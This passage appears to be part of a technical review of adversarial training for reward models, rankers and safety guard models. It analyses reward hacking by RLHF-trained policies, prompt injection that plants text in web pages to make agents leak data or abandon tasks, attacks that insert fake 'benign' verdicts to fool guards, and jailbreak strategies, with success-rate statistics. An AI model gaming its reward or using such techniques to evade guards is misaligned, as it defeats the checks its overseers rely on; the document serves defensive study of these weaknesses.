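### Which gains are statistically significant

The gap between 88.0% for the reward model trained on random edits and 68.3% for the one trained on HotFlip edits is too large to be sampling noise. If the 300 attacks on each model were independent, $z$ would be about 5.8. They are not independent, because there are three per prompt, but $z$ is still 3.4 if each prompt counts as a single attack. The smaller drop from 95.3% to 88.0% is less certain, with a $z$ of 3.2 when counting all 300 attacks and 1.9 when counting the 100 prompts.

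Tamber and colleagues instead tested whether robustness rises steadily with training strength. For each prompt, they calculated the rank correlation between training strength and the edits needed, which equals 1 when the two orders agree perfectly. They corrected for multiple comparisons with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. The correlations for the reward models were as follows.

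| Training | Random edits | HotFlip edits | Language-model swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| HotFlip edits | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Inserted text | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Paraphrases | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

With 100 prompts, an average correlation of 0.35 or more remains significant after correcting for all 70 comparisons across the three model types. Training on random edits, HotFlip edits or inserted text therefore improved resistance to all three editing attacks. Training on perturbed embeddings improved resistance to random and HotFlip edits. The correlations for paraphrases are too weak to show improvement.

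Training on random edits had a correlation of 0.87 with the retriever's resistance to HotFlip, and the improvement was consistent across queries. But even the strongest training made the attack need only eight more edits, which an attacker would hardly notice.

### Edits and inserted text

Training on edits gave little protection against inserted text. Inserting an unrelated sentence raised the score of a highly relevant passage 21.1% of the time in the base reranker. The rate was 23.0% after medium-strength training on random edits and 21.8% after HotFlip training. Low-strength training on random edits raised it to 28.9%, while training on inserted text lowered it to 0.2%.

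Conversely, training the reranker not to raise a passage's score for an inserted advertisement apparently didn't protect it against token edits. The HotFlip search succeeded on every passage and needed 52 edits on average, ten fewer than for the base model.

Perturbed embeddings gave mixed results. In the retriever, stronger perturbations steadily lowered the success rate of sentence insertion, but only from 31.2% to 27.0%. In the reward model, the rates at the three strengths were 3.97%, 1.99% and 4.01%, compared with 2.33% for the base model. A developer who tested only the medium strength would have concluded that perturbed embeddings helped a little.

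Training on inserted text transferred poorly to edits except in reward models. HotFlip needed 142 edits against the reward model trained on inserted text, more than the 123 it needed against the one trained on perturbed embeddings, even though the inserted-text training examples contained no token swaps. Tamber and colleagues don't establish why reward models differed.

The combined method largely removes the need to choose one type of alteration to train on. Its reward model did best or tied for best against random edits, HotFlip edits and inserted sentences. Its reranker did slightly worse than specialised ones against some attacks. For example, HotFlip succeeded 94.5% of the time against the combined reranker and 88.3% of the time against the one trained only on HotFlip edits. The combined method applies only one of the three alterations to each text, so it includes fewer HotFlip examples,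 which may explain the difference.

### How a small test budget inflates a defence

Howe and colleagues changed their training recipe along with the strength of their test attack, but Tamber and colleagues varied only the test budget. They ran the search over random edits on the base retriever and on one trained on random edits at high strength.

| Test budget | Base retriever | Trained on random edits |
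|---|---|---|
| 128 steps, 8 versions kept, 8 edits of each | 72.16% | 9.28% |
| 512 steps, 16 versions kept, 16 edits of each | 99.66% | 78.01% |

With the smaller budget, training appears to prevent 87% of the successful attacks. With the larger one, it prevents 22%.

An attack's success rate depends on how many edits the test allows. Suppose every attack needs 60 edits to succeed against the base model and 160 against the trained one. With a limit of 128 edits, the success rate is 100% against the base model and 0% against the trained one. With a limit of 512, it is 100% against both. Training adds 100 edits to the attack in either case, but the success rate exaggerates this gain in the first test and hides it in the second. This is why Tamber and colleagues also report the number of edits.

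The smaller budget can be the right one, because a service that limits each user's queries may face attackers who have to stop early. But an attacker who can download the model, or who trains a chatbot against it for thousands of steps, has no such limit.

### Training chatbots against the hardened reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts a reward model under continuous attack. The chatbot being trained, called the policy, generates responses. The reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the reward model scores bad responses highly, the policy can learn to produce them, which is called reward hacking.

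Tamber and colleagues trained policies from Llama 3.1 8B against three reward models of the same size, one ordinary and two hardened by the combined method at medium and high strength. They tried two sizes, 0.01 and 0.02, for the penalty that keeps a policy from drifting too far from the original model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then compared the policies' responses to 1,774 prompts, scoring each pair in both orders on a scale from −2 to 2.

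With the smaller penalty, Gemini chose the policy from the medium-strength reward model 46.3% of the time and the one from the ordinary reward model 42.6% of the time, and the medium-strength policy's average advantage was 0.07 points. With the larger penalty, the split was 46.1% to 39.9%, and the average advantage was 0.10 points. Both advantages were significant after correction for multiple comparisons, as were those of the high-strength policies. The medium- and high-strength policies did not differ significantly.

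Most of the improvement came from RLHF itself. Compared with the original Llama model, the policy trained with the ordinary reward model gained 0.29 points with the smaller penalty, and the policy trained with the medium-strength model gained 0.34.

The policies trained against hardened reward models also drifted less from the original model. Tamber and colleagues interpret this, together with the better ratings, as reduced reward hacking. But the medium-strength reward model may have produced better policies because it was more accurate, since it scored 67.8% on clean benchmarks and the ordinary one scored 66.9%. The high-strength model is better evidence that robustness helped, because its policies had the same advantage even though it scored only 67.1%. Tamber and colleagues didn't train policies against reward models hardened by a single method, so the experiment can't show whether random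 edits alone would have been enough.

### Training a policy to find the errors

A policy doesn't usually cheat by scrambling letters, so training on what an optimised policy actually writes is a natural alternative. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used reinforcement learning to train an attacker for this purpose. Their method, Adv-RM, looks for responses that the target reward model $R_1$ scores highly and another reward model $R_2$ scores poorly. The attacker's reward is

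$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T$ is the average score of ordinary responses to the prompt, and the constant $C$ ensures that responses scoring below $T$ always get a lower reward than those above it. With $\lambda$ between 8 and 12, the attacker gains most by finding responses that $R_2$ scores very low.

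These responses are new texts, not altered copies, so they can't take their label from an original. Bukharin and colleagues treat strong disagreement between the reward models as a sign of low quality. Human annotators largely agreed, preferring the ordinary response in 100%, 83% and 79% of the attacks on three leading reward models, with about 50 attacks on each. Some weaknesses were crude, with one model rewarding responses that repeated the prompt and another rewarding responses without punctuation. But the method misses any bad response that both reward models score highly.

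Another language model was a less reliable check. Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the reward model for which human judges had confirmed 83%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the adversarial responses may fool language-model judges too. They also counted an attack as confirmed only if the judge chose the same response in both presentation orders, so an inconsistent judge would lower the rate.

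For adversarial training, the researchers paired about 1,000 of the attacker's responses with better ordinary ones, added the pairs to the original data and retrained the reward model from scratch. They trained a new attacker against the new reward model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the final policies worse, probably because the examples were too similar.

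RLHF with the hardened reward model kept improving the policy for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary one. RRM, a method that pairs responses with random responses to other prompts and needs no attacker, was also a strong baseline, though training was less stable than with Adv-RM. Random examples seem to have provided some of the benefit here too. Two rounds of Adv-RM and the final policy training took 672 GPU-hours, three times as much as conventional RLHF.

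Neither Bukharin and colleagues nor Tamber and colleagues tested their reward models against the other group's attack. Robustness transferred poorly between edits and inserted text, so it would be risky to assume that a reward model trained with Adv-RM resists a long search over token swaps.

Another option is to leave the reward model unchanged and train a separate detector. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train an auditor to recognise an attacking policy's responses from the reward model's internal representations. During RLHF, the auditor reduces the reward for suspicious responses. They report that an auditor trained in one domain also helped suppress exploits in others.

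Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, steer an existing policy one token at a time instead of training an attacker with reinforcement learning. At each step, they choose among the policy's likely next tokens according to the reward model's score. Steering a well-behaved policy towards low scores produces good responses that the reward model underrates, and steering a badly behaved policy towards high scores produces bad responses that the reward model overrates. The method covers both kinds of error, unlike the hinge penalty. The experiments used two datasets about harmful and harmless responses.

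The researchers altered only the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already ranked most confidently. The retrained reward models were more robust on average to misspelled or capitalised harmful words, repeated phrases and added length. But Llama 3 generated these test changes without searching for errors in the retrained models, so the test was not adaptive.

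## Classifiers trained on synonyms and paraphrases

Synonyms and paraphrases read naturally, so they are harder for a filter or a human reader to notice than scrambled letters or nonsense suffixes. Training on them is only useful if the original label still fits the new text, and the easiest ways to produce such text often change the meaning.

### A fast search for synonyms

A synonym attack replaces words with synonyms one at a time until the classifier makes a mistake. Older attacks run the classifier once for every candidate synonym of every word. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reduced this to one backward pass per replacement.

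The fast gradient projection method (FGPM) uses word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to push antonyms apart, and it counts any word within a fixed distance of the original as a synonym. It scores each synonym by the dot product of the gradient and the change in the word vector, which is the same estimate of the increase in loss that Ebrahimi and colleagues used for character swaps. It then makes the highest-scoring replacement, recomputes the gradient and repeats, changing at most a quarter of the words.

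The synonym attack FGPM took 29 seconds to make 200 adversarial examples against an LSTM, an older type of neural network, that sorted news articles by topic. The next fastest synonym attack took 643 seconds, and the strongest, a genetic algorithm called IGA, took 13 hours. At those speeds, attacking each of the 120,000 training articles once would take under five hours with FGPM and about 327 days with IGA. FGPM lowered the LSTM's accuracy from 90.5% to 31.0%, nearly as far as IGA, which lowered it to 26.5%.

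Throughout adversarial training, Wang and colleagues attacked the current version of the classifier. They gave clean and attacked texts equal weight and penalized differences between the classifier's outputs for the two versions of a text. The table shows the accuracy of the LSTM and two other networks on 200 news articles under a new IGA attack.

| Classifier | Clean training | FGPM examples | FGPM examples and output penalty |
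|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 30.0% | 75.0% | 88.0% |
| LSTM | 26.5% | 83.0% | 88.0% |
| Bi-LSTM | 25.5% | 86.0% | 87.5% |

The FGPM examples alone account for 78% to 98% of the gain. IGA doesn't use gradients, so the classifiers can't have resisted it merely by making their gradients uninformative. Accuracy on the full clean test set fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. Nobody trained on IGA examples for comparison, but doing so could have added little on these articles, because accuracy under attack was already within 3.5 points of clean accuracy. The gap was wider on a harder set of Yahoo questions, where the CNN scored 72.0% before the attack and 62.5% under it.

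The test may have favoured the classifier. Wang and colleagues took their synonym distance from the paper that introduced IGA, so the two attacks probably chose from much the same words. A classifier that had learned to treat those words as interchangeable would resist both attacks.

### Imitating an attack with random synonyms

FGPM as published works only on classifiers whose word vectors don't depend on context, which excludes BERT. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) used a cruder method on BERT. They used the gradient to find the most important words in each training text, up to 40% of its words, and replaced each one with a random word of similar meaning. The sampling favoured less similar words, because attacks do too. They did not check whether the new text fooled the classifier.

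They compared this with training on real attacks. They trained one classifier on examples that an attack called TextFooler had made once, in advance, and another on examples from a faster attack, which they ran against the current classifier throughout training. The table shows TextFooler's success rate against each finished classifier on news topics (AG News) and short reviews (Yelp).

| Training | AG News | Hours | Yelp | Hours |
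|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 85.0% | 0.3 | 90.5% | 0.5 |
| Random similar words | 52.4% | 5.6 | 29.8% | 9.1 |
| Saved attacks | 56.2% | 45.2 | 95.1% | 56.9 |
| New attacks throughout training | 34.5% | 160.3 | 59.5% | 107.9 |

On AG News, random similar words gave 65% of the benefit of new attacks in 3.5% of the training time. On Yelp, they gave almost twice the benefit of new attacks. Saved attacks gave no benefit on Yelp. On AG News, they did slightly worse than random words, but the difference could be chance ($z$ ≈ 1.7).

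Hauser and colleagues suspect that Yelp reviews are so easy to attack that most attacks succeed after changing few words, and the classifier learns little from the examples. Of the saved Yelp examples, 26% differed from the original by one or two words, compared with 11% for AG News. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison also favoured random words, because the classifier trained on them had twelve passes through the Yelp data. The one trained on new attacks had only five because of the compute involved. The clean baseline had two, so some of the gain over it could come from longer training.

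TextFooler also picks its replacements from the same word vectors that supplied the random words. Random words were much less useful against BERT-Attack, which takes its candidates from a language model. With both restricted to similar words on AG News, training on new attacks lowered BERT-Attack's success rate from 20.7% to 9.4%, while training on random words lowered it to 18.6%, only 19% of that reduction.

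Hauser and colleagues got TextFooler's success rate below 5% by having BERT classify eight randomly reworded copies of each text at test time and adding up the outputs. But they ran the attack on BERT without this step, then applied the step to the texts the attack produced. They acknowledge that a real attacker would face the whole system and could search against it.

### Synonyms that change the meaning

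Hauser and colleagues also asked crowd workers whether individual replacements preserved the meaning of a passage. Ten people rated each replacement on a seven-point scale. TextFooler did best, but only 24% of its replacements had an average rating above "somewhat agree". The figure was 7% for BERT-Attack, which is the basis for the strong attack in the toxicity experiments.

Most attacks replace several words. If a share $v$ of replacements preserve the meaning, independently of each other, an attack with $i$ replacements preserves it with probability $v^i$. For TextFooler, this probability is 24% with one replacement, 6% with two and 1.4% with three. Averaging over the number of words each attack changed, Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve the meaning.

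This is a stricter standard than adversarial training needs. Changing the meaning of one word in a review can still leave the review clearly positive. Zhu and colleagues' raters still judged most altered toxic comments to be toxic, so the 96% is not a good estimate of how many labels become wrong.

However, much of the attacks' success comes from drifting away from the original text. TextFooler's similarity check compares each version with the previous one, so small changes add up. When Hauser and colleagues changed the check to compare each version with the original, TextFooler's success rate against ordinary BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

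### A training target from the guard model's own scores

A paraphrase can change every word at once, so a list of synonyms can't cover every paraphrase. Pinneri and Louizos had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, write responses to prompts from ToxiGen and then rephrase each response several times. The same model checked that each paraphrase kept the meaning.

That check is not very reliable. On a standard set of sentence pairs, people had rated only 64% of the pairs it accepted as very similar. It should do better on deliberate paraphrases, since three quarters of the standard pairs were not equivalent, but it will still accept some bad ones. One of the paper's examples lists "Prevent any unauthorized access" as a paraphrase of "Don't let anyone in", but the two instructions mean different things.

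The guard model gives each paraphrase a score $p_i$ from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). Training moves all the scores in a set towards a single target $\hat p$ by minimising

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|p_i - \hat p\right|$$

No human labels are involved, so everything depends on how the target is chosen. Pinneri and Louizos convert the scores to log-odds and measure the skew from the quartiles:

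$$B = \frac{Q_1 + Q_3 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1}$$

The target is the set's 25th percentile if a few unusually high scores skew it, and the 75th percentile if a few unusually low scores do. For a roughly symmetric set, the target is slightly below the middle, such as the 40th percentile.

If five paraphrases score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.98, their average is 0.51, and training on it would teach the guard model to call all five safe. The skew is 0.75, which makes the target 0.20, so the guard model learns to call all five unsafe. The same rule can also set a high target. Scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 give a target of 0.80, even though two of the paraphrases looked very unsafe. In cases like these the method follows the majority, although Pinneri and Louizos call it conservative. If the guard model misjudges most of the paraphrases, training therefore teaches it to misjudge the others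 too.

They trained small adapters on six guard models. The flip rate below is the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase changes the model's label. Accuracy is measured on the human-labeled BeaverTails dataset.

| Guard model | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
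| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

Pinneri and Louizos report a 58% reduction in variability, which matches the average relative fall in these flip rates. Their plots also show the scores clustering more tightly. The reported accuracy gain of about 2.5% is also relative, equivalent to 1.6 percentage points.

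Each flip rate is an average across three groups of responses (confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe), weighted equally. Confidently safe responses hardly ever flipped before training, so a handful of unsafe ones can dominate the average. A consistent classifier can also be inaccurate. ShieldGemma 2B ended with the lowest flip rate of the six, but its accuracy was below 50% on a task with two labels.

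Using a plain average as the target produced fewer flips among ambiguous responses (14% for the larger models and 3% for the smaller ones) than using the skew-based target (29% and 32%). This was partly because the plain average raised the scores, in some models so much that no response remained confidently unsafe. It was the worse target despite its lower flip rates, because it reduced accuracy by 0.7% and 1.3% in relative terms, while the skew-based target raised it by 2.8% and 2.4%.

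The gains carried over only partly to styles absent from training, such as legalese and pirate talk. Flips among confidently unsafe responses fell for all six models, but flips among confidently safe responses rose for three. For Granite Guardian 8B, one of the three, they rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. Between 56% and 82% of ambiguous responses still flipped in at least one of the new styles.

### The average paraphrase and the worst one

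Consistency training reduces the average disagreement within a small set of paraphrases that a language model happened to write. An attacker with a harmful response wants the single paraphrase with the highest safety score, out of all those that keep the content:

$$\max_{a \in P} \; p(a)$$

Here $P$ is the set of permitted paraphrases. Suppose one in a thousand gets a harmful response past the guard model. A random sample of ten paraphrases will contain none of these 99% of the time, so training has nothing to correct and the flip rate looks low. An attacker who tries 5,000 independent paraphrases has a 99% chance of finding one, and an attacker who uses the guard model's scores to guide each rewrite may need far fewer.

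Pinneri and Louizos state that their method addresses natural variation and not adversarial attacks, and they did not test it with an adversarial search. Such a search would be fairly easy to run on the guard model before and after training. A language model could rewrite each harmful response repeatedly, keeping the version with the highest safety score. People would then have to check that the selected versions were still harmful. The nearest evidence is discouraging, since *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* found that paraphrase training barely reduced the success of searches over small edits.

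### Restyled responses and reworded requests

A change of style can make a judge miss harmful responses, even without a search. Eiras and colleagues tested four judges on chatbot responses that a language model had rewritten in three styles. The rewriting hardly changed the labels humans gave. The table shows how many of the 50 harmful responses each judge missed.

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
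|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The HarmBench judge's rise from 6 to 18 is significant by McNemar's test regardless of how the misses overlap. WildGuard's rise from 1 to 6 falls just short of significance. Whether ShieldGemma's rise is significant depends on the overlap, which the paper doesn't report.

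How well a classifier did on restyled text did not predict how well it resisted deliberate tampering. Eiras and colleagues also added a long, harmless refusal before and after each response, leaving the harmful content in place. WildGuard then missed all 50 harmful responses and Llama Guard missed 14, while the HarmBench judge still missed only 6.

Rewording matters much less when the classifier is judging something other than the reworded text. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe. They reworded the user's request in six ways, including typing errors, a polite style and a human paraphrase, and left the action and its history unchanged. They compared how often each guard changed its verdict with how often it did so after a trivial change in spacing. Rewording raised that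 rate by at most 1.4 percentage points for general-purpose models. The increase was larger for some purpose-built guards, up to 3.5 points for ShieldAgent. Translating the request had larger effects, and ShieldAgent changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili.

These results are reassuring for agents, but they are weak evidence about classifiers of harmful text. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request altogether, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts as it had with the original requests, so its stability under rewording is unsurprising. Their measure is also less strict than a flip rate that counts a response if any of its paraphrases changes the label, and they didn't search for damaging wordings.

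### Judges compared with human labels

Attacks on a chatbot can also change how its responses read, and judges then have to rate text unlike what their developers tested them on. The people who labelled the 6,642 responses for *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or above counting as harmful. They rated only 1,437 of the responses harmful, so StrongREJECT, the judge that had flagged them all beforehand, was right about 22% of the time. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round.)

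The four judges tested averaged 53% or 57% accuracy (the paper gives both figures) on a balanced subset of 2,746 responses, where guessing would give 50%. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench judge scored 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

Changing the threshold wouldn't help much. The judge JailJudge scored a harmful response from Llama higher than a harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

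The researchers correct reported attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. With a precision of 22%, a reported success rate of 80% would become about 18%. This removes false alarms but doesn't account for harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled those, so the corrected rates could be too low.

Combining several judges does not reliably fix this, because on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Training targets taken from a guard model's own scores have the same problem. Llama Guard 3 is one of the four judges here and one of the guard models that Pinneri and Louizos trained. On responses where its verdicts are close to chance, training it to match its own scores would make its errors more uniform without reducing their number.

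## Guard models retrained on attacks written by language models

Pinneri and Louizos generated their paraphrases with a model that had no access to the guard model's scores, so it couldn't target the guard's mistakes. Other developers use a language model to write attacks directly. Some generate them from a written policy, as Anthropic did for its Constitutional Classifiers, but two other methods start from attacks that have already succeeded. WARD uses a model to search for attacks that the current guard misses. Rapid Response uses a model to write many similar attacks after a real one gets through.

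### How WARD alternates attack and training

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARD*, trained a guard of the same name for web agents, which are language models that read pages, click and type on a user's behalf. The guard runs alongside the agent to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a page to make the agent leak data or abandon its task. It comes in sizes of 0.8 and 2 billion parameters. It reads the user's task, the page's text and a screenshot, then writes out its reasoning, the suspected goal of the attack, the location of the injected text and a label, malicious or benign.

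The first stage of training used 177,585 examples, about half of them malicious. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the injected text without feedback from the guard. The second stage added 10,500 benign pages and 10,500 attacks that also address the guard itself.

The third stage alternates between attack and training. Gemini receives a page, an attack goal and a place to put the text, and writes a candidate attack. A second Gemini prompt, the validator, checks that the text serves the goal and could plausibly redirect an agent. If the text passes, the guard labels the page. When the guard catches the attack, Gemini writes another, up to five times per page. The new prompt includes the guard's reasoning, the validator's advice and a record of what worked or failed elsewhere on the same site. The search continues until the guard has missed ten attacks per site.

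The guard then trains on those successes by reinforcement learning. It writes six answers for each page, and training makes the better ones more likely. An answer earns 1 point for the right label and location, 0.5 for the right label alone and nothing for the wrong label. In the next cycle, the attacker targets the updated guard. The process runs for three cycles. Only the guard's weights change, and the attacker improves solely through the notes in its prompt.

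Cao and colleagues mix in benign pages in proportion to the attacks to keep the guard from classifying every page as malicious. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which trains a chatbot and its attacker in turns, adds harmless requests for the same reason. The two sizes of WARD raised false alarms on 0.26% and 0.25% of 7,605 steps in ordinary web tasks. The two sizes of an earlier guard, WebAgentGuard, raised them on 7.2% and 13.1% of the steps.

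### What the alternating stage added

Cao and colleagues tested the guard by running the same attack search on websites absent from training. They measured the sample success rate, which is the share of pages on which at least one attempt succeeds, and the attempt success rate, which is the share of all attempts that succeed. The attempt success rate is much lower because it includes every failed attempt on pages where no attempt succeeds.

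Both rates fell over the three cycles and ended near zero with five attempts per page. The table shows the sample success rate with ten attempts, together with recall, the share of malicious pages that the guard caught.

| Guard and training | Recall, ordinary attacks | Recall, attacks also aimed at the guard | Sample success, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, first stage | 98.80% | 65.83% | not tested |
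| 0.8B, first two stages | 99.33% | 100% | 28.75% |
| 0.8B, all three stages | 99.60% | 100% | 5.62% |
| 2B, first stage | 99.27% | 41.34% | not tested |
| 2B, first two stages | 99.47% | 100% | 21.88% |
| 2B, all three stages | 99.67% | 100% | 3.12% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 160 pages, four from each of 40 sites. If so, the number of pages with a successful attack fell from 46 to 9 for the smaller guard and from 35 to 5 for the larger one. Both drops remain statistically significant if each site counts as a single observation ($z$ of about 2.7 and 2.5). If the search stops at the first success, the smaller guard's 9 successes in 160 pages mean that about 0.6% of attempts succeeded. Attack success rates were much higher against existing guards and rose further as the attacker got more attempts.

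The first stage used nearly 87,000 malicious examples from the same language model, and by the end of the second stage recall on ordinary attacks was above 99%. Yet an attacker with ten attempts per page could still get past the guard on more than a fifth of pages. The third stage used far fewer examples. Its seed data covered 53 sites, so if each site belonged to one cycle, it collected at most 530 successful attacks. This suggests that searching for the guard's mistakes helped much more than adding examples. But the third stage also switched to reinforcement learning, and Cao and colleagues didn't test that training on attacks generated without the search, so part of the gain could come from the change of method.

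The same Gemini model also writes the attacks for both training and the test, from the same instructions, so a guard could learn patterns specific to that model's attacks. The test does use new websites and gives the attacker twice as many attempts.

### Other attackers and attacks on the guard

A better check used PIArena, a testing framework in which GPT-5.1 rewrites injections in several styles, keeps the most promising and rewrites those again. The 1,700 test cases involved answering questions, summarising documents and completing code, and included no web pages. Attacks succeeded 3.2% of the time against the smaller WARD model and 3.1% against the larger. They succeeded an average of 45.7% of the time against DataSentinel, an existing injection detector, and about 92% against two others, PromptArmor and PromptGuard.

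These figures are impressive, but Cao and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for the same tasks. WARD had trained on web pages, while these tasks gave it plain documents and code without a screenshot. It would score just as well if it flagged most unfamiliar text. Cao and colleagues also didn't test the version of WARD from before the third stage, so the result doesn't show whether alternating training helped on these tasks.

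In a separate test, the injected text contained a false "benign" verdict in the guard's own output format. Both sizes of WARD caught every attack on five test sets, wherever the text appeared. Without the second stage, the larger guard had caught as few as 17% of them on one set. That exact text was absent from training, but the training examples were similar and also presented a false verdict as the ground truth, in ordinary sentences. Nobody searched for a more effective version of the text. The ten-attempt test didn't explore this weakness either, because the adaptive attacker was instructed not to mention a detector.

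*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) reports similar success with another guard. Training nearly stopped such attacks for the families it covered, but false alarms on harmless content with similar tampering rose from 0.2% to 0.7%. WARD may have the same problem, because its benign training pages contained no such tampering.

Results from outside the project are much worse. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) attacked eleven defences for browser agents, including WARD, and succeeded 91.99% of the time on average, so the success rate against each defence must have been at least about 12%. Their attacks put a harmful link behind an ordinary-looking button, whereas WARD's training attacker only wrote text.

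One of WARD's failures may be impossible to fix by changing the guard. The attacker inserted a box of made-up search results, in the format the user had asked for, and WARD labelled the page benign. The correct label depended on whether the listings were true, but nothing on the page showed this, and a box of genuine results could look identical.

### Training the attacker as well

In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) update both the classifier and the generator. The generator rewrites labelled texts in several languages, with instructions to keep the label. The researchers add the rewrites that the classifier gets wrong to its training set and retrain it from scratch. They then train the generator to prefer the rewrites that caused errors over those that didn't.

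They prove that an idealised version of this process converges to an equilibrium in which neither model can improve by changing alone. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a penalty keeps the generator close to its original behaviour. If $L(\tilde x)$ is the classifier's loss on a text $\tilde x$, the generator's best response is

$$p_{\text{new}}(\tilde x) \propto p_{\text{original}}(\tilde x)\; e^{L(\tilde x)/\beta}$$

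where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 1$, a loss of 5 makes a text about 148 times as likely relative to one with no loss. If the original generator wrote that text once in a million tries, the new one would still write it only about once in 6,700. The classifier can therefore be at equilibrium and remain weak against texts that the generator rarely produces. Deng and colleagues report higher F1 scores on six safety benchmarks, which is useful but doesn't measure resistance to a fresh attack.

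A trained attacker can also start repeating the same kind of attack. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), an attacker and a chatbot trained in turns, and by the last few rounds of attacker training, 83% to 88% of the attacks had the same opening. The share was just as high when the chatbot stayed fixed, so competition between the two models wasn't the cause. The chatbot had learned to prefer the right response on nearly all its recent training pairs, yet more than half of the attacks still succeeded. These results come from one run, and the target was a chatbot rather than a guard. WARD's attacker has fixed weights, but its notes on past successes could make its attacks repetitive too, and Cao and colleagues don't report how varied they were.

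### Rapid Response and the value of copies

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to comply with a harmful request. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) assumes that developers can recognise a successful jailbreak after the chatbot has answered, even if they can't stop it at the time. The paper studies six jailbreak strategies, including role-play, encoded requests and conversations that escalate gradually.

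Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, is given one observed example of each attack strategy, summarises how it works, and writes a similar prompt for a different harmful request. It makes 1,000 attempts per strategy. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, which screened prompts for three chatbots, on these prompts and an equal number of harmless ones from WildChat. They then set the classifier's threshold so that the system refused as many prompts as before.

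Fine-tuning the guard cut attack success by a factor of more than 240 on the strategies it had seen, and by more than 15 on new variants of them, such as a request in a different code. As an alternative, the researchers had a language model write text-matching patterns from the same examples. The patterns also worked well on seen strategies but lost much more of their effect on new variants than the fine-tuned guard did, so fine-tuning seems to have taught the guard more than particular phrases.

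Peng and colleagues tested what the copies contributed by training another guard with the observed jailbreaks repeated in their place, keeping the dataset the same size. Across seen and new variants, attacks succeeded 12% of the time against that guard and about 1.3% of the time against the one trained on the full set of copies. The published reductions imply that roughly 38% succeeded originally, if the rate was similar for seen and new variants. In that case, the repeated jailbreaks and harmless prompts would account for about 70% of the total reduction. Training on the copies instead of repeats eliminated nearly nine tenths of the remaining successful attacks.

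The quality of the copies mattered less than their number. Among writing models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, switching from the weakest to the strongest lowered attack success by about 40% in relative terms, and not every step up helped. Some copies were also wrong. One was supposed to ask for a dangerous device but asked for a community warning signal instead, and it was still labeled harmful. Such errors could teach the guard to refuse harmless requests. The refusal test might not reveal this, because it also used WildChat prompts, taken from a version filtered to remove inappropriate content.

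The 15-fold figure probably overstates the protection against a persistent attacker. Peng and colleagues designed the new variants themselves and seem to have fixed the test prompts before retraining the guard, so the test was probably not adaptive. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that injections from real websites succeeded against web agents on only a few percent of tasks when replayed unchanged. After a language model revised the injections using feedback from each agent, their average success rate was 78.79%.

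### Costs and blind spots

As the guard improves, successful attacks become rarer, which makes the later cycles of WARD's search more valuable but also means they take more compute. If a share $q$ of pages yields a success within five attempts, collecting ten successes takes about $10/q$ pages and up to $50/q$ attempts. That is up to 200 attempts per site when $q$ is 25%, and up to 5,000 when it is 1%. Each attempt calls Gemini to write the text and usually again to check it.

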